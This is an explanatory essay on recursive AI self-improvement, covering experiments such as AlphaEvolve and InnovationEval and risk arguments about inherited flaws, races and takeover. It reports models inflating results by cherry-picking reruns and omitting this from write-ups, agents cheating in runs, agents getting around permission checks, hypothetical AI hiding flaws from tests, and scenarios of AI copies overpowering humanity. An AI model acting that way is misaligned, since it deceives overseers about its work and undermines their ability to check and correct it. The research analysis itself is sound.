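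Some of the measured gain was probably luck, because choosing the best of many agents on a small test favours those that happen to suit it. The system chose its best Polyglot agent using 50 tasks, on which that agent scored 38%. The chosen agent scored 30.7% on the full test, while the original agent scored about 14% on both, so the improvement was nearly a third smaller on the full test.

The rest of the gain carried over fairly well to a newer model and a different benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved software solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the original software. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. Evolving on Polyglot helped less on SWE-bench, raising the score from 20% to 24.5%.

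In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people had fixed the language model, the archive and the rule for choosing parents. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the best agent it produced still fell short of the best commercial systems. Ord expects software around an unchanging model to run out of improvements. The experiment does not settle whether this kind of loop does so, because Zhang and colleagues did not know whether a longer run would have produced further gains.

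Later systems can modify more of their own procedure. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and reports that they made gains in several domains. Another, Live-SWE-Agent, improves its own tools while working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

### AlphaEvolve

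The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the model it ran on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that did change its own model, though only slightly and with people's help. AlphaEvolve uses the company's Gemini models to suggest changes to a program. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator.

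AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply large matrices that made an important part of Gemini's software 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also sped up another common component of language models by as much as 32.5% and removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. Its improvements to job scheduling in Google's data centres recover an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power.

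AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so the gain in training time did feed back into the system, but the effect was small. If every round cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds. Faster training also doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next improvement unless developers use the time they save to train a better model. The labour saved may matter more, because optimising this kind of code used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. That speeds up one part of AI research.

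In mathematics, the company tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Most of these experiments took only hours to set up, because mathematicians had already stated the problems precisely. Setup was harder for the experts described in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), who wanted to use AlphaEvolve in their own work. They first had to work out exactly what they wanted the system to look for, and they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions.

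### Inside the AI companies

A company that uses its current models to help build the next ones creates a larger loop than any of these experiments. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed figures. Anthropic estimates that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's new code. This is probably conservative, because the company could not trace all of Claude's contributions and some of the lines not credited to Claude were generated automatically. The report also gives an eightfold rise in code per engineer, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

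Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. These fixes improved a service rather than the model behind it. The extra code has also made human review a bottleneck. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change, and found that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

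#### Speeding up a training program

Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

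The comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold speedup itself, which depends on how inefficient the original program was. Anthropic warns that the figure does not represent a speedup in real training. Even if it did, the effect on a whole project could be small. If optimising code takes 10% of a project's time, doing it 52 times faster would still leave the project taking about 90% as long as before.

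#### An open research problem

Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents, which proposed and ran all their own experiments, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000.

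The agents had far more working time, since two people working ordinary weeks would work about 80 hours in total. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, which is a serious limitation because a laboratory that wants to improve its largest models needs discoveries that work at that size. Even so, this is stronger evidence than the speed test, because the agents had to decide which experiments to run.

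#### Choosing the next step

To test research judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments from records of its researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems. In each, the researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Various models were given the work up to that point and prompted to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025.

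These moments favoured the models, because Anthropic had chosen ones where the researchers made mistakes. When it repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the rates from the two tests applied to all of a researcher's decisions, the model would make the better choice more than half the time only if the researcher made mistakes in over two-thirds of them. The improvement between November and April is more impressive, though it amounts to only about 17 extra moments, and the judge was a Claude model.

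Models may still be useful to a researcher who asks for suggestions and can recognise the good ones. Anthropic argues that models do not need good research judgement to speed up progress, because most advances come from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, researchers could spend nearly all their time choosing directions and leave the rest to Claude.

#### A model that trained another model

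OpenAI came closer to having one model build another. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a short, loosely specified prompt asking it to post-train Luna. Sol found suitable settings, chose the chips, started the training and checked that it was running properly.

An OpenAI employee, Jason Liu, later explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol adapted it for Luna, which Liu said saved two researchers about two weeks. This was useful work on a real product, but Luna is smaller and less capable than Sol, so Sol was not building a better successor to itself. OpenAI also reported that Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on an index of research tasks, such as finding faults in research systems and improving training recipes. OpenAI designed the index and judged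 the results itself.

### Trying to match a human discovery

In most of these successes, people chose a goal that a computer could score. Outside researchers have tested whether AI can also invent new methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report results from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had to invent a new post-training technique. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access.

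Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced it. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time. This small gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

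Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best of many runs will look good even if the method does nothing. If the standard deviation is one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The records show that both models had recognised this problem and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were.

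This undermines automated research even when the agents find something, because people have to check every result. Lenat found the same weakness in EURISKO, where the easiest way to earn a high score was to exploit the scoring.

By the time Owen and Bye published, there were newer models whose training data probably included the original paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partially reconstructing the human method, which it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 also tried to reconstruct the method but stopped after several disappointing experiments. No model matched the original result, even when it had memorised the paper or could read it during the test, so part of the difficulty was in making a known idea work.

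InnovationEval covers only one discovery, and its comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. It compares their work with a successful, published human method without counting the human ideas that failed before it. A typical human researcher might also fail to invent something as good on demand. These points do less to excuse the models' misleading write-ups and their trouble with a known method.

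### Research without a fixed score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on research without a numerical target. The Princeton-led team gave the agent one research question from each of two papers that had not yet been published. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agent's work as they would a submission to a leading conference. This method, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, suits open-ended questions and prevents the agent from looking up the answer.

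One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that works with tables is given unfamiliar data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. The authors gave the first paper 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

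The agents did all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey beforehand, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The authors also found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to the approaches the authors themselves had taken early on.

The agents struggled when those ideas ran into difficulties. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly on the basis of small, artificial tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work, although it had more than four days left. One of the authors called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with over half of their model budget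 unspent.

The agents had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. AI may therefore be better at criticising research than at doing it, which would be useful for training. But both papers were bad, so the experiment could not show whether the agents' reviewer would have accepted a good one.

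Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw most of the same failures. This time the agent ran out of money in just over two days. They also tried recursive self-improvement on a small scale, giving Fable 5 the records of some pilot runs and asking it to improve the agents' software. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to address the underlying problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine had improved similar software by testing each new agent on ten programming tasks and the promising ones on dozens more, but no comparable test exists for a six-day research project.

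Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts by the agents to inflate their results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted those claims. The model cannot fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol inflated its results in InnovationEval but honestly reported a negative finding in the repeated shadow evaluation. The goal may matter, since the task in InnovationEval was to achieve a higher score, while the task in the shadow evaluations was to write a paper that would satisfy reviewers.

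Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The human graders' criticisms are specific enough that these biases probably do not explain the low scores. A more important limitation is that the agents did not use the strongest models available. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test it fairly on this work.

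### Learning from experience

A human researcher who abandons a bad approach usually learns something from it. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it can carry lessons from one attempt to the next only in notes or other stored text. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested this kind of learning with Earthborne Rangers, a complicated and fairly obscure game about exploring a wilderness. Its benchmark, EBR-bench, counts how many of 21 objectives a player achieves.

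In the first results, published in July, leading models did not improve across 30 attempts. They tried few of the available strategies, although they had been told only the last few attempts would count. A guide written with an expert player's advice helped them achieve only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, and their scores remained far below the expert's 20.

Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. The best human player had used the card too, but the organisers banned it to test broader learning. As of 4 December 2026, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that leading models perform better on average than the median human player, and occasionally as well as the best.

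A high score could reflect what a model already knew, so Epoch AI also measures learning directly. It compares models given ten attempts with models given two, taking the better of the last two scores in each case. At the time of an outside audit in July, the difference was either negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from the extra attempts in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained 2 or 3.

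AI systems can therefore learn from experience to some extent without retraining, and this ability improved within a few months. But the gains from practice still seem to level off quickly. Epoch AI stopped giving models 18 attempts because the extra practice had little effect. The outside auditors thought the set-up might hold the models back, for example because the models were poor at reorganising their notes. Epoch AI agreed that the set-up probably does not measure the most they could learn.

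### Which links are closed

The experiments don't show how much AI progress depends on the work that agents do badly. If Anthropic is right that most advances come from repeated testing and repair, AI already does much of what self-improvement requires. But if progress depends on noticing that a whole approach is wrong, the shadow evaluations are a better guide, and faster experiments will mostly produce more results for people to sort through. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know which kind of work matters more to the leading laboratories.

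The table rates the main links in the loop as of early December 2026. A link is closed if AI systems, once given a goal, have done that work in an experiment without human help. It is partly closed if they succeeded only in a narrow case or with important parts fixed by people, and open if they have not yet done it in these experiments.

| Link in the loop | State | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
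| Writing code and running experiments | closed | agents did all the engineering in the shadow evaluations |
| Optimising a program against an automatic test | closed | 52-fold speedup of a small training program |
| Improving the software around a model | partly closed | the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains fed back, but the model and search procedure stayed fixed |
| Making training and chips more efficient | partly closed | AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% and improved one chip circuit |
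| Learning from earlier attempts | partly closed | up to 5 extra objectives from practice in EBR-bench, with little benefit from further attempts |
| Judging open-ended research | partly closed | AI reviewers raised many of the experts' objections, but had no good papers to recognise |
| Inventing a better training method | open | at most 15% of the human method's gain in InnovationEval |
| Choosing problems and abandoning dead ends | open | neither agent restarted a failing project in the shadow evaluations |
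| Building a more capable successor without people | open | Sol post-trained a smaller model, mostly with an existing recipe |

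## How bootstrapping would change the danger, and what danger remains without it

Some steps towards a complete loop have become easy. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train a language model from scratch. The system did so after one prompt with almost no detail on how to proceed. The resulting model was poor, which did not surprise Conitzer, given how small it had to be.

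The danger of a complete loop depends partly on what it would produce, and even people who worry about it picture very different outcomes. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, which tried to list the conditions under which starting the loop would make sense. The proposals ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members had three outcomes in mind. In the mildest, AI becomes far better at hacking and proving theorems but stays mostly digital. In a more serious one, it acts directly on the physical world, perhaps by running factories full of robots, but people can still follow its reasoning. In the most extreme, people understand too little of its reasoning to give useful feedback. Better computer security would help a great deal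 with the mildest outcome and perhaps not at all with the most extreme.

### Less time to respond

Suppose a government needs six months to notice a dangerous ability, agree on a response and carry it out. If AI capability doubles every six months, the systems are twice as capable by the time the response takes effect. If it doubles every month, they are 2⁶ = 64 times as capable.

Ord expects the loop to speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to understand what is happening. The speedup would matter less if these kept pace. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to monitor, restrain and interrupt them. They note that control can remain adequate as the gap widens if safeguards have enough margin, but a faster loop uses up that margin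 sooner. A safeguard that works until systems are ten times as capable would last about 20 months at the slower rate above and a little over three months at the faster one.

Requiring a person to approve each step may not help if that person can't evaluate it. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding on bail who sees that a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it much harder to resist a superhuman system that argues its successor is safe.

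Having to run physical experiments would slow some dangers down. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that make progress by testing ideas. More intelligent agents chose better ideas to test, but every agent had to wait equally long for a test to finish. Tests took 100 times as long in the simulated physical world as in the digital one, and even an agent that always chose the best idea took about 95 times as long to finish there. In the digital world, making agents wait for permission at certain steps cut a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

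These results depend on the assumption that intelligence cannot shorten a test, but a clever researcher may think of a quicker one. Some tests cannot be sped up, such as finding out what a drug does over decades of use. Luuk accepts that the protection is weaker in purely digital work, which includes much of AI research and most computer attacks.

### Fewer lessons from weaker systems

Engineers often learn how to make a technology safe from early versions that fail in minor ways. If a company releases a model every six months and capability doubles in that time, five releases come between a model and one 64 times as capable. If capability doubles every month, the next release is already 64 times as capable. Ord thinks jumps this large would remove society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

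The company could instead release a model every month, but each would be replaced after a month by one twice as capable, and some failures take longer than that to appear. Conitzer says leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated them.

Slow progress lets people learn only about faults that appear in weaker systems. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares an AI takeover to a revolution, in which people quickly start fighting once they see a chance of winning. If AI systems behaved well until they could take over, even decades of good behavior would be poor evidence of safety.

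### Flaws that pass to successors

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, imagine two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a reusable skill and earns a high score with it. A later model that trains on the second agent's work learns the same shortcut, so the mistake outlasts the agent that made it.

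Such flaws could add up across generations. Suppose each successor has a 0.99 probability of keeping the goals that people intended, independently of the others. The probability that no generation has gone wrong is then 0.99ⁿ after n generations, or 0.90 after 10 and 0.37 after 100. A hundred generations would take a century at one a year, but less than two years at one a week.

Assuming that generations fail independently ignores why they might fail. Suppose the 1% is the chance that the training method shared by every generation is faulty. The method then either works every time or fails at the start, so the chain is still intact after 100 generations with probability 0.99. The risk could also change from one generation to the next. If it halves each time, because better systems are better at safety research, the chain stays intact forever with probability 0.98. If it doubles, because more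 capable systems are harder to assess, the probability falls to 0.18 after seven generations.

Testing each successor makes the intended goals much more likely to last. If a test catches 90% of the flawed ones and developers rebuild those, only about 0.1% of accepted successors are flawed, and the probability that the goals last 100 generations rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Correcting flaws later also helps. If each generation has a 10% chance of finding and correcting an inherited flaw, the probability that the current system has the intended goals levels off at about 0.91 instead of falling towards zero.

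That calculation assumes a flawed system does no permanent harm before somebody repairs it, and does not resist repair. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with what people intend, could deliberately corrupt every later one. Such a system would hide the flaw from the tests, so the chance of repair could be close to zero.

Checks may also be less reliable than they look, even when nobody is cheating. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of automated researchers helps show that the next is safe. They argue that much of this work has no clear test of success, and that people make systematic errors in judging it. If developers train automated researchers to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that reviewers miss.

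Systems with the same weights and training data are also likely to make the same mistakes. Two checkers that each miss 10% of flaws will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls the result a "false confidence trap", in which companies trust cheap checks and use AI more widely while the AI's alignment gets worse.

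Using several kinds of checks together may work better than relying on one. In the simulations in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), every safeguard used alone either failed to stop deceptive traits from taking over a population of models or greatly reduced performance. Improving the evaluators while also adapting the tests worked.

### Experiments on inherited traits

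Researchers have begun to measure how traits pass down a line of real models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to prefer owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained words and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. They repeated this for ten generations, in three separate lines.

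The first model mentioned owls every time Vo and colleagues asked it to choose an animal. The next generation did so 56% of the time and the tenth 21%, although none of the later models had trained on any text about owls. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, the tenth generation never mentioned owls. Its internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as before, and adding that difference to the original model made it mention owls. A behavioural test can therefore miss a trait that a model still has. The researchers had chosen two of the three lines of models because their first models produced plenty of usable numbers, so the rate of decline may not be typical.

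Bootstrapping would be more dangerous if it amplified a model's flaws. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery or contempt for humanity, and trained each generation on the previous one's output. The traits mostly stayed the same or faded. In the experiments that trained on documents, a trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials, and the models' writing usually got worse as it did. Traits did grow reliably when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers. Starting each round from the original model mostly prevented this.

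This fading is somewhat reassuring about flaws that spread by accident, but none of the models was trying to preserve its trait or becoming more capable. Good traits such as honesty might also fade, as the preference for owls did, if developers instil them only in the first model and leave its descendants to learn from one another.

Competition could also erode good goals. In the mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), aligned systems have a disadvantage that self-directed ones don't. Once people stop penalising the self-directed systems, the aligned ones decline unless people keep rewarding them in other ways. They decline faster when more AI generations fit into one human generation.

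### A wider lead

If capability doubles every six months, a rival six months behind is half as capable as the leader. If it doubles every month, the same rival is 1/64 as capable. Ord thinks this wider gap makes it more likely that one developer will end up with most of the power, and others may then be unable to restrain it if it misuses its systems or loses control of them. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) think improvements in software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country. If the feedback loop also included chipmaking and the industry behind it, they expect power to be spread across more countries and industries.

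The prospect of a lead also affects the decision to start. Conitzer models two parties that each gain 1 by starting their own loop, but each loop does expected damage r to both parties. If the damage from two loops adds up, starting changes a party's own result by 1 − r whatever the other does, so a selfish party starts if r is below 1 and doesn't if r is above 1. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2r, which is negative when r is above 1/2. When r is between 1/2 and 1, the parties are therefore in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by starting but both would be better off if neither did.

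Two loops may be no more dangerous than one, for example if every loop would end humanity or none would. With r at 1.5, each party should then hold back as long as the other does. But once one party has started, the other bears the same damage whether or not it joins, and joining improves its result from −1.5 to −0.5.

Conitzer compares this to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other might as well do the same, although both would be better off agreeing not to. He thinks they could end up in this position out of habit, because they had always lit tiny candles that did no harm.

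Conitzer leaves out the loss from falling behind because his argument works without it. If that loss is F and damage adds up, a party does better by answering a rival's loop with its own whenever r is below 1 + F. A faster loop makes F larger, so parties could feel forced to join a race that none of them would have started.

### Ways the loop could help

AI systems that speed up AI research could also speed up research on alignment, the effort to make systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five AI agents a small model with a measurable fault, such as deception or flattery. For up to 48 hours, the agents proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single chip and shared the results.

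The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults in the study, including on a test the agents never saw, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced human researchers had proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best of these after about six hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts. Agents were caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score.

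They also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, that version scored close to the released model on the ten faults. This is good evidence that AI can help correct faults that people know how to measure. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about faults that nobody can safely measure, such as a tendency to do serious harm when given a real opportunity.

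Developers could also build limits into the self-improvement loop. *SAHOO* (2026) describes a method that measures how far a system has drifted from its goals as it improves itself, and enforces fixed constraints. With this method, the system improved on three kinds of task while its alignment stayed stable.

Conitzer welcomes AI's help with alignment research but calls relying on full automation a "Hail Mary", or desperate last attempt. Building the system that takes over the research would be people's last piece of alignment work, so they would have to get that system right themselves.

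As Chalmers noted, AI systems might also refuse to build successors. Salib (2023), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most would have good reason to refuse, because an improved AI would threaten the original just as AI smarter than people threatens people. He allows that some systems may not recognise the danger, and that others may solve the alignment problem and improve themselves safely. The second exception might not protect people, because such a system could make its successors loyal to its own goals, whatever those were. Developers could also replace a model that refused with one that didn't.

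Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect the opposite of Salib. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. People might not like the changes, since a system corrects only what it regards as a flaw. Anthropic thinks sufficiently wise models might halt development if they could not make it safe, but it also warns that rare faults in today's models could compound as the models build their successors.

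### Danger without a loop

Even if bootstrapping turned out to be impossible, people might still create dangerous superintelligence without any help from AI, according to Salib, who thinks self-improvement is less likely than most people assume. Capable AI could also transform other fields without improving itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if AI does not improve itself and developers stop adding computing power. Some of that progress could be in weapons.

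Existing AI systems have abilities that would be dangerous even if no better model ever appeared. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious weaknesses in important software within weeks. Defenders now struggle to fix weaknesses as fast as AI finds them, and an attacker with a similar model could exploit the ones not yet fixed.

Human-level AI could be dangerous without becoming superintelligent if there were enough copies of it. Karnofsky points out that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, for about a year. If each copy needed a thousand times as much computing power as he assumed, there would be only several hundred thousand, but they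 could still earn money to pay for more copies. Karnofsky thinks such a population could find human allies and servers safe from shutdown, and eventually overpower humanity. He deliberately leaves open whether the copies would have that goal, so his argument shows that the danger doesn't require superintelligence, but not that a takeover is likely.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe other routes to catastrophe, in which people misuse AI, or organisations deploy it carelessly or competition leads them to neglect safety. People could also hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose the ability to take them back. None of these requires an AI system to improve itself or have hostile goals. Luuk adds that even a system of low intelligence can do enormous damage if people give it control of something dangerous, or if it has instructions for causing harm and the means to follow them.

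These risks need not threaten humanity's survival. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence of severe harm is not by itself evidence of extinction, because people are spread across the world and may be able to adapt and recover. Anyone who predicts extinction also has to explain why recovery would fail.

### What the answer changes

If intelligence cannot bootstrap itself, there would probably be more time, more warning signs in weaker systems and more rivals able to restrain a reckless developer. People would also remain involved in building each generation of AI, with repeated chances to correct its faults. But they would still have to give AI systems the right goals and prevent misuse.

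Whether intelligence can bootstrap itself also affects which precautions are worth taking. Ord mentions limits on how much capability may increase each month, compulsory pauses at certain levels and bans on some forms of recursive self-improvement. These measures are most useful if self-improvement could run out of control, but a monthly limit on progress would not stop someone from misusing a model that already exists. Luuk recommends restricting what AI systems can do and keeping dangerous knowledge away from them, which would help at any level of capability.

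## Whether uncertainty is a reason to act as if intelligence can bootstrap

Precautions against a runaway loop have downsides even if no such loop is possible. The 2014 participant thought people should act as if intelligence can bootstrap itself anyway, because about 10⁵² future lives are at stake. That conclusion follows only if caution would make a catastrophe less likely and its expected benefit outweighs its downsides. The participant did not discuss the downsides, presumably because almost any harm looks small beside the loss of 10⁵² lives.

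### Where the number comes from

Bostrom gives the figure in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, there will be 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Spreading through space would allow at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. If future minds run mainly on computers, the minimum rises to 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of a hundred years.

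The last figure assumes that humanity settles a large part of the reachable universe, that software can have experiences and that a life in software matters as much as any other. Bostrom points out that a reader can doubt these assumptions without changing the conclusion much, because someone who gives the estimate only a 1% chance of being right should still expect 10⁵⁰ lives.

In the same paper, Bostrom calls Maxipok a rule of thumb at best, because people have moral aims other than preventing existential catastrophe. He offers it to altruists who are deciding where to put their effort. It gives them an outcome to aim for, but doesn't require them to treat an uncertain claim about machines as true. He also counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, as an existential catastrophe. A permanent ban on advanced AI could therefore fail by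 Maxipok's standard.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that intelligence can bootstrap itself, d the amount by which caution lowers the risk of catastrophe if it can, N the number of lives at stake, and C the cost of caution, also measured in lives. Caution pays when

p × d × N > C

Suppose that, if intelligence can bootstrap, caution lowers the risk of human extinction by 5 percentage points, and that caution does as much harm as 10 million deaths. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, caution is worthwhile when the probability that intelligence can bootstrap exceeds 10 million / (0.05 × 8 billion), or 2.5%. Someone who is 90% sure that bootstrapping is impossible should therefore choose caution, which would save 40 million lives on average, but someone who is 99% sure should not, because it would save only 4 million.

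With 10⁵² lives at stake, p has to exceed only 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads 145 times in a row. No evidence could justify that much confidence in the impossibility of bootstrapping. Even a mathematical proof wouldn't be enough, because the chance that everyone who checked it missed a mistake would be far greater than 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Evidence about self-improvement is therefore irrelevant to the decision under the large number, but under the modest one it is decisive for anyone whose p is near 2.5%. The modest calculation also depends on how much caution lowers the risk. If the reduction is half a percentage point instead of five, the break-even probability rises to 25%.

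### Acting as if a claim were true

People often give some weight to a claim they think is probably false, without acting as if it were true. For example, homeowners buy fire insurance because a fire is possible, but they don't move their furniture out, as they would if they expected one.

The same difference appears when there is more than one level of caution. Suppose that slowing AI development costs 10 million lives and lowers the risk by 5 points if bootstrapping is possible, while stopping costs 300 million and lowers it by 10. Counting only living people, the expected number of lives saved, minus the cost, is:

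| Policy | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow down | −6 million | +30 million | +390 million |
| Stop | −292 million | −220 million | +500 million |

Stopping is better than slowing down only if the probability of bootstrapping is above 72.5%. Someone who thinks the probability is 10% should slow down, but would stop if they acted as if bootstrapping were certain, and that would do far more harm than good.

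With 10⁵² lives at stake, stopping is better than slowing down whenever p exceeds about 6 × 10⁻⁴³. The participant's phrase "act as if" is then accurate, because every realistic probability leads to the same policy as certainty. Without the 10⁵² figure, the uncertainty supports some caution, and how much depends on p.

### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Many people distrust a calculation that evidence cannot affect. Bostrom himself illustrated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, obtained by magic. Pascal thinks the chance that this is true is one in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is still 100 happy days, which he values more than the wallet, so by his own principles he should hand it over.

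Decision theorists call it fanaticism to let a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any ordinary consideration. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines a version in which any good outcome, however good, is worth less than some tiny chance of a vastly better one, and any bad outcome is preferable to some tiny chance of a far worse one. Harris's *Summary* gives the example of a donor with £1,500 who can either pay for mosquito nets that will probably save a life or support a brain-simulation project that is probably physically impossible but would have an immense payoff if it succeeded.

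Rejecting fanaticism is surprisingly hard without accepting something else that looks wrong. Suppose a dying woman is certain to live one more year, and someone offers her a 99.9% chance of living ten years instead, with immediate death otherwise. This is a good trade, and so is the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and reduces her remaining chance by 0.1%. After 10,000 such trades, she has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of living for 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and will otherwise die at once.

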